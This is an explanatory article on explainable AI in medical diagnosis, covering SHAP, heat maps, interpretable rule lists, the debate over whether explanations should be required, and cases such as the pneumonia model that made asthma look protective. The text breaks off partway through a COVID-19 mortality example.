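# Explainable AI in Medical Diagnosis: Clinical Trust, Audit and Learned Rules That No Expert Has Checked

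## What an explanation of a diagnostic AI system is

A diagnostic AI system is software that takes data about a patient, such as laboratory values, an X-ray or an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity), and returns a diagnosis, a grade of severity or an estimate of risk. An explanation is any output meant to show a person why the system gave a particular result or how it works in general. Clinicians want explanations to help them decide when to believe a result. Auditors want them for audits, which are structured examinations of a system for faults, with documented methods and findings. Research on building and testing explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI.

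### Training and testing a diagnostic model

Most current systems learn from past cases. Developers collect the cases, label each one with the answer the model should give, and run an algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs come close to the labels. In *Contrastive Learning for Multi Label ECG Classification* (2026), for example, researchers used 33,732 ten-second ECGs from their own hospital to train and test a model that matches each recording to a sentence listing its findings. They used each patient's recordings for either training or testing, never both, since a model can otherwise score well by recognising patients from its training data. Labels can also come from events. The model in *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Risk Assessment Tool* (2026) estimates the risk of death in hospital for elderly patients with low blood oxygen after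 surgery, and its label is whether the patient died.

The finished model usually serves as decision support. It shows the clinician a risk estimate in the electronic record or a flag beside a scan, which the clinician is free to ignore.

Developers most often report a model's accuracy as an AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The review *Deciphering knee osteoarthritis diagnostic features with explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists a network that used X-rays to predict who would need a knee replacement within nine years, with an AUC of 0.87. If we repeatedly paired a random patient who needed a replacement with a random patient who didn't, the network would give the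 first patient the higher score in about 87 of 100 pairs.

A good AUC does not show how the model produces its ranking. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that prints the word PORTABLE in the corner of the film. A network trained there to detect pneumonia could do rather well by detecting that word. The word would then be a shortcut, a spurious association that a model uses because it predicts the label in the training data, though it is not a sign of the disease. This shortcut results from a confounder, a factor, often unrecorded, that influences both an input and the outcome and so creates a misleading association. The confounder here is how ill the patient was before the X-ray.

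External validation means testing a model on patients from a hospital, region or period other than those it was built on. It can catch some shortcuts, such as reliance on a mark that one hospital prints in the corner of its images and another may not, but it will miss any shortcut that both hospitals share. The researchers separated the patients in the ECG test described above, but the test was not external because every recording came from one hospital.

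### From written rules to learned ones

Early medical programs were easier to explain because people had written the reasoning down. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised on antibiotics for severe infections using several hundred if-then rules drawn from specialists. Under Rule 009, for example, a round, Gram-negative organism is probably *Neisseria*, with a certainty of 0.8. MYCIN's builders composed every rule from 60 standard parts, so the program could translate any rule into English. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, attributes much of the program's ability to explain its reasoning to this translation. When MYCIN requested a fact, such as whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY to see the question the program was trying to settle, the facts already established and the rule that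 required the missing fact. Typing HOW showed where an established fact had come from, which was sometimes just an earlier answer from the physician.

The advice was good. Yu, Fagan and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, had eight outside specialists rate prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases, without telling them that one of the prescribers was a program. The specialists' ratings found MYCIN's choice acceptable 65% of the time, against a mean of 55.5% for five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty. Ten cases are few, and MYCIN never entered routine use. But physicians of the time seem to have cared less about perfect accuracy than one might guess. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 of them to rate what a consultation program should be able to do, on a scale from −2 to +2. Explaining its advice came top of fifteen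 items, at 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. (More than half of the sample had signed up for a course on medical computing, so these were not average doctors.)

In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's builders later gave five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Persuasion is a somewhat doubtful reason, since a persuasive explanation can accompany a wrong answer. They also conceded that although MYCIN could display the rule that led from a stain to an organism, it contained no information about the medical reasons why the rule was true.

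Writing rules by hand is slow, and it captures only what experts can put into words. A learned rule is an if-then condition on patient data that an algorithm derived from records, not one a clinician wrote. Wang and Rudin (2015), in *Falling Rule Lists*, ran such an algorithm on 961 breast masses seen on mammograms. In 35 seconds on a laptop it produced this list, which a reader works through from the top, stopping at the first line that fits:

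| Condition | Risk of cancer | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular shape, age 60 or over | 85% | 230 |
| Otherwise: spiculated (spiky) margin, age 45 or over | 78% | 64 |
| Otherwise: ill-defined margin, age 60 or over | 69% | 39 |
| Otherwise: irregular shape | 63% | 153 |
| Otherwise: lobular shape, density 2 or more | 40% | 63 |
| Otherwise: round shape, age 60 or over | 26% | 46 |
| None of these | 10% | 366 |

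This list is an inherently interpretable model, one whose working a person can read directly, so it serves as its own explanation. Its lines have to be read in order, because the 63% risk in the fourth line applies only to patients with an irregular mass who did not match any earlier line. The algorithm selects rules that fit the records without consulting a doctor, so some researchers add an expert check, in which clinicians judge learned rules or explanations against medical knowledge before use.

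Neural networks, which now dominate the reading of images and ECGs, have no such list. A network computes its output from adjustable numbers, often millions of them. Anyone with access can inspect them all, but a single number rarely corresponds to anything a clinician could name. People therefore usually get a post-hoc explanation, an account produced after the fact for a model that nobody can read directly.

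### The forms an explanation takes

Feature attribution gives each input (a lab value, a pixel, a stretch of ECG) a score for how much it contributed to the output. The best-known method for tables of patient data is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. For example, a hypothetical model estimates the risk of death in hospital from three facts: age over 75, high lactate (a blood marker of poor oxygen supply) and low blood pressure. Its estimate when none of these facts is known, called the base value, is 10%. Age over 75 adds 5 percentage points whatever else is known. High lactate alone adds 10 points and low blood pressure alone adds 5, but the two together add 25. A patient with all three therefore has an estimated risk of 40%. The difficulty is deciding how to divide the extra 10 points that appear only when high lactate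 and low blood pressure occur together.

SHAP's answer is to reveal the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and average the step that each fact causes. Lactate adds 10 points in the three orders where it comes before blood pressure and 20 in the three where it comes after, so it gets 15. Blood pressure adds 5 or 15 and gets 10. Age gets 5. The sum comes out exactly:

40% = 10% (base value) + 5 (age) + 15 (lactate) + 10 (blood pressure)

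Lundberg and Lee justify the method with a theorem. Among explanations that add up contributions in this way, only one satisfies three conditions: the contributions sum to the model's output, a missing input contributes zero, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the input's effect grows or stays the same. The number of input combinations to evaluate doubles with every added variable, so software estimates the contributions, often by assuming that the inputs are independent of one another. Lactate and blood pressure are not independent in real patients, so an estimate that assumes they are draws on combinations of values that hardly any patient has.

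The 15 points for lactate are also a fact about the model, so they don't mean that lowering the lactate would lower the patient's risk. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, makes this point about post-hoc explanations generally and warns that they can be unstable. Even so, Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, found that SHAP, a post-hoc method, was the dominant method in their field. They also found no standard way of evaluating explanations.

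A heat map, also called a saliency map, is a feature attribution drawn as colour over an image or ECG. Many are made with Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), a method for convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of pattern detectors. The last of these layers produces a set of coarse grids, each recording where one pattern appears in the image. For each grid, Grad-CAM computes how much the score for a diagnosis would change if the grid's values rose slightly, and averages this over the grid to get a weight. It then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to fit the image. Before stretching, the map is max(0, Σ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ), where *A*ₖ are the grids and *α*ₖ are their weights.

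This way of computing the map has two limits. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the map has 14 × 14 cells, so on a chest film 35 centimetres wide each cell covers a square 2.5 centimetres across, larger than many things a radiologist looks for. Setting negative values to zero also removes any evidence against the diagnosis. The knee review reports Grad-CAM maps that highlighted narrowed joint space and bone spurs on X-rays of arthritic knees, but even a well-placed map marks only a location, and the viewer has to work out why that location mattered.

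Other explanations point to similar past cases or to prototypes, which are typical examples that the model has learned to compare new patients with. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) gives the example of a survival model that might place a patient between a prototype with short survival and one with moderate survival, and predict an intermediate risk. The network in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (2019) learned prototype heartbeats from ECGs, including a premature beat followed by a long pause, and a clinician could see the closest ones beside the new tracing. This resembles how doctors reason from remembered patients, but they still have to work out how the two cases are alike, and they may pick a different similarity from the one the model used.

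Named clinical concepts avoid that guesswork. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a network to predict ten findings that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, from a knee X-ray, and then to grade arthritis from those findings alone. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that one value, and the grade changes accordingly. The network was no less accurate on this task than an ordinary one, with a root mean square error of 0.418 against 0.441. However, training it required images on which radiologists had already graded every concept, and a correction means little if the model's "bone spur" value does not track bone spurs.

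Finally, a language model, a network that generates text word by word, can write an explanation. For an ECG, it might write: "The ST segments are raised in leads II, III and aVF, which suggests a blocked artery supplying the lower wall of the heart." A clinician can check that sentence against the tracing in seconds. But the model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes the calculation behind the diagnosis.

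### Faithful, plausible, trusted

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model used, and plausible to the extent that an expert would find it reasonable. For the network that detects pneumonia by reading the word PORTABLE, a heat map that highlights the corner of the film is faithful but implausible. A paragraph about a cloudy patch in the right lung is plausible, but even if the patch is there, the explanation is unfaithful because the network didn't use it. Most clinicians would probably prefer the paragraph, though only the heat map would lead an auditor to the fault. A rule list is always faithful because the rules are the model, but it can still be implausible, as when a rule learned from pneumonia records made asthma look protective.

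It is easy to mistake a measure of plausibility for a measure of faithfulness. Lundberg and Lee compared SHAP with the explanations that ordinary people gave for very simple models, one of which returned a "sickness score" of 5 for fever or cough alone and 2 for both together. SHAP matched people's answers better than rival methods did. Those people knew how the score worked, so their agreement is some evidence of faithfulness. A clinician looking at a heat map does not know how the network works, so her approval is evidence only of plausibility.

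Trust is a person's stated or measured willingness to depend on a system. It differs from appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Suppose a model reads 90 of 100 scans correctly. A radiologist who accepts every result trusts it completely and makes ten errors. Those errors are cases of over-reliance, also called automation bias, which means following the system when it is wrong. An explanation that makes her more confident in every result would not prevent them. A useful explanation would make her question the ten wrong results without making her doubt the correct ones.

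Researchers have measured trust far more often. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, 37 of which used feature attribution. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust, 24 reported that explanations raised it. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept an incorrect output; two found that they did, and two found harm. Six studies are too few to support firm conclusions, and the median study in the review had only ten clinicians.

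Different kinds of study answer different questions about explanations. Laboratory tests compare an explanation with the model's behaviour, for instance by hiding the highlighted region to see whether the output changes. These tests can reveal an unfaithful explanation without a clinician's involvement. Experts can identify learned rules that contradict medical knowledge, although a rule that looks sensible may still be wrong. Surveys and interviews record what clinicians want and how much they say they trust a system. Researchers need controlled experiments with some deliberately wrong outputs to find out whether an explanation changes decisions, but these mostly use selected cases, away from the pressures of a ward. Studies and audits of deployed products capture those pressures, but it is hard to separate the explanation's effect from the effects of the prediction, the software and the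 hospital's habits.

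## The arguments for and against requiring explanations

The dispute is over whether hospitals and regulators should reject an accurate diagnostic system because it comes without an explanation. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on this question and found no consensus, nor any movement towards one over the six years the publications span. Some of the confusion comes from mixing two demands. Many ethicists want every clinical system to come with some explanation, whether post-hoc or not. Others want only inherently interpretable models used for high-stakes decisions, and regard post-hoc explanations as part of the problem.

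### Catching errors

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, argue for explanations of either kind. They note that even a well-validated system will be wrong about some patients, and that a clinician who sees only a risk score cannot tell which ones. If she can also see what the score is based on, she can compare that with her medical knowledge and override the system when its reasons make no sense. Amann and colleagues expect this to work much better for systematic errors, which recur because the training data did not represent some kind of patient, than for random ones.

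The argument for requiring explanations only works if the explanation of a wrong output looks different from the explanation of a correct one. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, doubt that current methods can support decisions about individual patients. They object that a heat map leaves the viewer to guess why the highlighted area mattered. Suppose a network reports pneumonia and the map highlights a cloudy patch at the base of the right lung. The map would look the same whether the patch was pneumonia or a piece of collapsed lung, and a radiologist will probably assume that the network relied on the same signs she would have.

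Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an extreme example from an ordinary photograph of a dog. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" was almost identical to the map of the evidence for "transverse flute". Readers cannot see this similarity if developers publish only the map for the correct label.

The objection applies less to explanations that score named inputs. If the scores show that a risk estimate is high mainly because of a potassium reading, and the doctor knows that the blood sample was damaged, she has a good reason to discount the estimate. This is a recording error, roughly the kind that Amann and colleagues thought explanations would help with least. So the answer may depend on the form of explanation and whether the clinician knows something that makes the stated reasons look wrong.

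### Answering to patients and courts

A doctor also has to justify her decisions to other people. Amann and colleagues compare AI with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), where a consenting patient should learn the basic principle and the risks but need not learn every detail. They think a doctor cannot explain even that much about an opaque system. They add that a model built to maximise survival may be a poor fit for a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering.

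Critics answer that informed consent has always concerned risks and benefits, not mechanisms. Blackman and Veerapen point to idiopathic diagnoses, where the disease has no known cause, and cite an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom. The comparison is limited, because a doctor who calls a disease idiopathic can say which tests she ran and what she ruled out, while a black box doesn't show how it reached its diagnosis. Still, a patient who worries about survival and suffering mainly needs to know which outcome the developers trained the model to predict. He can learn that from ordinary documentation, without an explanation of his own result.

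Courts raise a similar problem, whatever the local law requires. Amann and colleagues fear that doctors will follow an opaque system simply to avoid blame. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a court should ask whether the doctor decided reasonably, using everything available to her. They compare a black box to a clinical guideline, since about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. But a doctor can normally see from a guideline which patients it covers and explain why hers is an exception, which is harder to do when a system gives her only a number.

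A post-hoc explanation might not help much in court. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that it can obscure an investigation, because it only approximates the calculation that led to a mistake. Many products also chain several models together, so an investigator would have to combine several partial explanations.

### Finding faults and new knowledge

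There is much less disagreement about developers using explanations. Amann and colleagues want developers to use them to find shortcuts before a system reaches clinical validation, and some prominent sceptics agree. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends explanations for auditing and monitoring systems. Babic and colleagues accept that researchers may use them to generate hypotheses.

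A developer can test what an explanation suggests, whereas a doctor deciding about one patient at night lacks the time and the data to do so. If a heat map highlights the corner of a film, the developer can cover that corner on a thousand films, run the model again and see whether its accuracy falls. Because she can run such tests, a method that misleads her half the time may still be worth using.

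Explanations might also reveal medical relationships that nobody knew about. This is a good reason to study models but a weak reason to require explanations at the bedside. The editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* (2023) describes an argument by Pierce and colleagues that accuracy is enough to justify a decision about today's patient, while causal explanation mostly benefits future patients. Researchers would still have to test any relationship an explanation suggested. Doctors once had a plausible mechanism for giving drugs against irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, but the drugs increased deaths.

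### Rudin's case against post-hoc explanations

Rudin first argues that a post-hoc explanation can't match the original model for every possible patient, because one that did could replace the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong for some patients, and the user doesn't know which ones. For example, an explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of patients misdescribes it for the other 10%.

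A second model can match the original model's outputs without showing how the original produced them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data she discusses, so a second model that used race could reproduce most of the predictions. The explanation would then be based on race, which the original model never used.

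This argument applies best to surrogates, which are simple models that developers fit to the outputs of a complex one. SHAP's contributions do sum exactly to the output, but they also omit information. In the earlier example, the 15 points for lactate don't show that its effect depends on blood pressure.

Some philosophers reply that a simplification, such as the ideal gas law, can be a real explanation. That seems right, but physicists know roughly at which pressures the gas law fails, while a heat map doesn't indicate when it is unreliable. Rudin also moves too quickly from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the model, since a hospital can measure a model's accuracy without explaining how the model works.

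Her practical arguments are perhaps better. A doctor often knows something that is not in the database. With a readable score, the doctor can see whether the model has already counted it, and adjust the estimate if not. Short models also leave less room for data-entry errors. If a model needs 130 inputs and each has a 1% chance of being entered wrongly, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. For a model with three inputs, it is about 3%.

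Rudin suggests two rules. Under the stricter one, nobody could deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this rule so that the deployer would have to show that no such model exists. It is hard to see how anyone could prove that, given how many models there are to try. The milder rule would only require developers to report how well interpretable models performed on the same task, which is feasible and would produce evidence that is often missing.

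### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* trade off. Blackman and Veerapen regard the cost as a matter of mathematics. Interpretable models are a subset of all models, so the best of them can equal the best model overall but never beat it:

max accuracy (interpretable models) ≤ max accuracy (all models)

These positions are compatible, because the inequality allows the two sides to be equal. It also concerns the best models that could exist, but developers have to choose a model using data from a limited number of patients. A very flexible model may fit the peculiarities of those patients and do worse on new ones.

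Rudin expects a simple model to be nearly as accurate as the best one because of what she calls the Rashomon set, which is all the models whose accuracy on a given dataset is within some small margin of the best. Medical data are limited and noisy, so many different models may fall within that margin. A larger and more varied set is more likely to contain a simple model. This is a conjecture about what usually happens, and it doesn't guarantee that an accurate simple model exists for a particular disease.

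Finding the simple model is a separate problem. CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin helped develop, searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

(fraction of training cases misclassified) + *λ* × (number of rules)

where *λ* is the price of a rule. With *λ* = 0.01, a rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place. In a dataset of 1,000 patients, it must correct at least ten of them. A rule about a condition that only five patients have could never qualify, however important it was to those five, unless the developer lowered the price.

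The difference in performance between interpretable models and black boxes varies by dataset. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven sets of tabular data using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset, logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted to a probability) scored 0.701 against 0.716 for the best black box. On another, the better of two traditional interpretable models scored 0.448 against 0.638. A new kind of neural network, which its developers classify as fully interpretable, scored 0.634 on that dataset, but on a third it scored 0.878 against 0.942. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which black boxes were more accurate, though the loss of accuracy from choosing an interpretable model was limited.

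It may also take work to find the right interpretable model. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Some methods were consistently better at predicting a number, but no stable ranking emerged for sorting cases into two classes, which is the task in most diagnosis. For that task, the characteristics of a dataset also did little to predict which method would perform best. The study did not include black boxes, so it cannot measure the gap between them and interpretable models. It does suggest that one decision tree's poor performance is weak evidence that no interpretable model would perform well.

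Images are the harder case. Rudin says that networks which compare parts of an image with learned prototypes come close to the accuracy of ordinary ones, and the knee network of Koh and colleagues graded arthritis from named findings with no loss of accuracy. However, only the last stage of such a network is readable, and the layers that detect a bone spur or a resemblance to a prototype are as opaque as those of an ordinary network. Babic and colleagues accept Rudin's claim for patient records with a few meaningful variables but expect real losses of accuracy for images and genetic sequences. It therefore seems fair to ask the seller of a black-box risk score based on laboratory values to show what advantage it has over an interpretable model, but nobody can assume that an interpretable model will do as well on an X-ray or an ECG.

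### Validation instead of explanation

Blackman and Veerapen identify the philosopher Alex John London as the leading advocate of accuracy over explanation. London argues that doctors have long used treatments before understanding how they work. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is uncertain, and the evidence that it works justifies this. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they expected that removing more tissue would prevent more recurrences, until trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because people can understand it will miss more disease. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, discuss the charge that preferring interpretable models is a "lethal prejudice".

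Babic and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They think post-hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding", the false impression of knowing how a model works. They compare medical AI to a prescription drug, which many doctors trust because a regulator approved it, not because they have studied the trials. They propose that regulators require clinical trials of higher-risk systems, and that users be able to change the inputs to see how the output responds. Letting users test the model this way is itself a kind of explanation, and a fairly faithful one, since each answer comes from the model itself.

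They would use the most accurate model available to detect abnormal heart rhythms, but they make an exception for a model that decides who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. In that case they would use an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because they think people are entitled to know the rules by which others share out scarce care. *"Just" accuracy?* (2022) defends the same requirement on grounds of procedural fairness.

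One reply to London is that the lithium comparison treats two kinds of ignorance as the same. A psychiatrist may not know how lithium acts on the brain, but she knows why she chose it for this patient, and she would reconsider if the patient differed greatly from the people in the trials. With a black box, she doesn't know which facts about the patient produced the recommendation. Amann and colleagues add that the acceptance of unexplained treatments in medicine doesn't justify omitting an explanation where one is possible.

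Another reply is that validation covers only the populations and equipment tested. A drug's effect often carries over from one hospital to the next, whereas a model can fail because the next hospital uses a different camera. Blackman and Veerapen answer that clinicians can compare their patient with the published description of the training data. That works for age or ethnicity, but hardly for a scanner setting that nobody recorded. In such cases, an explanation of the model may show where it will fail before anyone has tested it there. For example, someone who knows that a network reads the word PORTABLE on films can predict trouble at a hospital whose films don't carry the word.

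Both sides cite the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. Asthmatic patients died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. London says that the model was right about the risk of death under the usual treatment, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs treatment. The remedy is to validate a model for one stated use and forbid the others. This is a good answer, but somebody has to notice the problem first. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed its prediction, because those patients would have had intensive care too.

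The appeal to validation also depends on validation taking place. Babic and colleagues themselves wrote in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the American market by showing equivalence to an existing product, usually without a clinical trial.

Recent papers have mostly made narrower claims. In *To explain or not to explain?* (2022), Amann, Vetter and colleagues, including the sceptic Gerke, warn that explanations can mislead and that some systems may not need them. Blackman and Veerapen conclude that a black box is acceptable if a clinician makes the decision, but not if the system acts alone. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) repeats the complaints that post-hoc explanations are unstable and unfaithful. Yet post-hoc explanations remain the usual kind in clinical AI, according to *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*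 (2026), so developers have not generally taken Rudin's advice.

### What each side predicts

Researchers can test several of these disagreements. If explanations help clinicians catch errors, clinicians who see them should override more of a system's wrong outputs and still follow the correct ones. Ghassemi, Babic and their colleagues would expect explanations to bring little improvement, or to make clinicians more confident in right and wrong outputs alike. A rise in trust would not show which side is right, because both can explain it.

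Rudin and Babic also expect post-hoc explanations to misdescribe models often enough to matter, which laboratory tests can check.

The case for interpretable models depends on clinicians recognising a dangerous rule when they read one. London worries that they will mistake a familiar-looking association for a cause. If experts reviewed a model's rules, removed the harmful ones and kept the useful ones, that would be evidence against his view. If they disagreed with one another, or removed rules that were odd but true, readability would be less useful than Rudin supposes.

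Those who put validation first should expect external tests and trials to expose the faults that harm patients. Their opponents expect some models to pass those tests despite a serious fault that only an explanation reveals.

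## Models that predicted well for the wrong reason

Some models seemed accurate but could have misled doctors. In the documented cases, they relied on patterns that came from the treatment patients had received, from gaps in the records and doctors' choices of tests, from a sample that was too small, or from marks that staff and equipment left on images.

### Treatment that hides a risk

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one of the project's datasets, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers nevertheless rejected the networks as too risky for patients and chose logistic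 regression.

They did so because of the rule that made asthma look protective. The rule came from another algorithm in the project, whose if-then rules were less accurate than the networks but easy to read. Caruana recalls in a talk abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that the team asked the project's doctors about the asthma rule at their next meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real and resulted from the intensive care these patients usually got. Caruana (2017) adds in slides that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

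An example with invented numbers shows how this pattern could harm patients. Suppose that 1,000 patients have both pneumonia and asthma. Under usual care 20% of them would die, but under the intensive care they actually get, 5% die. The risk for other patients is 10% under usual care. A model trained on these records will estimate a 5% risk for the patients with asthma, which matches the 50 deaths recorded among them. If a hospital then sends home everyone whose estimated risk is below 8%, all 1,000 patients with asthma go home. Even if treatment at home is no worse than usual care, 200 of them die instead of 50, so the discharge rule causes 150 more deaths. The patients without asthma stay in hospital, although their risk under usual care is half as high.

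The model estimates one quantity and the discharge decision needs another:

P(death | asthma, care as given) = 5%

P(death | asthma, sent home) = 20% or more

The records cannot supply the second number, because hardly any patients with asthma went home. Caruana notes in his slides that collecting the missing data by withholding treatment would be unethical.

The dangerous version of the model even scores better on ordinary accuracy tests that use the hospital's own records. If the example also included 9,000 patients without asthma, 900 of whom died, a model whose only input was asthma would have an AUC of 0.53 when it ranked patients with asthma as the safer group. Correcting it to rank them as the group in more danger would lower the AUC to 0.47, which is worse than guessing.

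The researchers in the 1990s knew several ways to correct what a neural network had learned about asthma, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got unusually aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy was protective and recommend sending them home. Caruana and colleagues are certain that the networks had learned the asthma pattern. This is a fairly safe inference, since the logistic regression had learned it too. In the logistic regression, however, anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

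Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. They used a type of model that adds up separate contributions to the log-odds of death (the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving):

log-odds of death = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *β*₀ is a baseline, each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one of 46 variables, and each *f*ᵢⱼ covers one of ten pairs of variables that act together. A doctor can see each curve as a graph. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than 0.846 for a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression.

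The graphs again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, get earlier and more aggressive care, but they had not confirmed it. If they are right, the earlier researchers had good reason to worry, and the earlier researchers' readable rules had revealed only part of the problem.

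Finding such a pattern is easier than repairing it. The simplest repair is to set the asthma curve to zero, but in the invented example this would give patients with asthma the same 10% estimate as everyone else, which is only half their risk under usual care. The records don't show how high the curve should be, so that has to come from medical judgement. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining could be worse, because wheezing is also among the 46 variables. The new model might recover part of the pattern from wheezing, where a reader would be less likely to recognise it.

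In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022), like London, thinks that whether the model needs repair depends on how people use it. He calls the original model a good one for health insurers.

### Blank values and doctors' orders

The pneumonia records also had a fault unrelated to treatment. The model's graph for heart rate showed high risk at very slow and very fast rates, but the same risk for all rates from 40 to 120. When Caruana and colleagues investigated, they found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The recorded rate was 0 for 91% of patients, apparently because whoever compiled the records had entered every normal or unmeasured rate as 0.

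Testing the model on patients from the same records would never reveal this, because their heart rates are coded the same way. But if another hospital entered a normal rate of 80, the model would have to make an estimate for a range with no patients in its training data. Clinicians reviewing rules learned from intensive care data found a similar problem with miscoded coma scores.

A missing value can also be informative. Most patients had no result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. The blank was recorded as 0, and the model predicted a lower risk for these patients. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors don't usually order this test for patients who look healthy. If so, the blank would reflect a doctor's judgment, and the model would be using that judgment to predict survival.

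Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model could predict from such traces. They collected data on 42.9 million stays at 973 American hospitals and trained neural networks on basic facts about the patient and the admission, and on the first day's charges. The charges for one patient with a heart attack included two tests for troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases), aspirin, heparin and a bed with continuous heart monitoring. They did not include any test results or the patient's blood pressure.

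The networks still came close to the best published models, which used full medical records:

| Outcome | AUC with first-day charges | AUC with full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The comparison is rough, because the published models came from two hospitals and had a full 24 hours of data, whereas a patient who arrived at 11.30 at night contributed only half an hour of charges. It shows that doctors' orders alone contain enough information to achieve most of the accuracy of models with full records, not that those models rely on the orders. Even so, it makes a high AUC much weaker evidence that a model has measured the patient's condition. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose that a model intended to guide doctors should first beat one given only their orders.

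They also cite a finding that patients with an abnormal white blood cell count had better three-year survival, on average, than patients whose count was normal but was tested at an unusual hour. A doctor who orders a blood test in the middle of the night is probably worried about the patient, and that worry can predict survival better than the test result.

A model of this kind could mislead the doctor whose decisions it learned from. Suppose she suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test, which comes back normal. She rules the condition out, but the model still reports a high risk because she ordered the test. If she takes this for independent evidence, she may order more tests, which could raise the estimate further. A doctor who failed to suspect the condition would order no tests, so the model would not warn her when she most needed it.

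Such a model can still help a hospital manager forecast how many beds will be free next week. For that purpose it doesn't matter whether the information came from the patient's body or from the doctor's judgement.

### A sensible rule from too few patients

The asthma rule looked wrong to anyone with medical training. A rule for predicting deaths from COVID-19 looked right, and it failed anyway.

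In *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) analysed blood samples from 485 patients in the Wuhan region of China. Their algorithm selected three markers: lactic dehydrogenase (LDH, an enzyme that rises when tissue breaks down), C-reactive protein (a sign of inflammation) and lymphocytes (a type of white blood cell). Yan and colleagues reported that a single small decision tree using these markers predicted deaths more than ten days ahead with over 90% accuracy, and they noted that high LDH fitted existing knowledge about damaged lungs. A doctor could have applied the tree by hand and would probably have found nothing to object to.

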